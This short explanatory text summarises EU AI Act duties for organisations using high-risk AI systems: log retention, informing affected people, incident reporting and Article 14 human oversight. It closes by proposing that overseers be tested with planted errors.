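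Article 26 of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for an annual audit, because January's entries would be gone by December. The article also requires organisations to tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, so the city should add those contacts to its recovery plan.

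Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human overseers must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse the system's output and stop it safely. The European Commission's text specifies "natural persons", so a second agent cannot be the overseer. It requires two people only for remote biometric identification. The article sets no standard for how often an overseer must catch a mistake. An office could have a trained officer, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and still approve nearly every bad change. Testing how many planted errors the office catches would show whether its oversight works.
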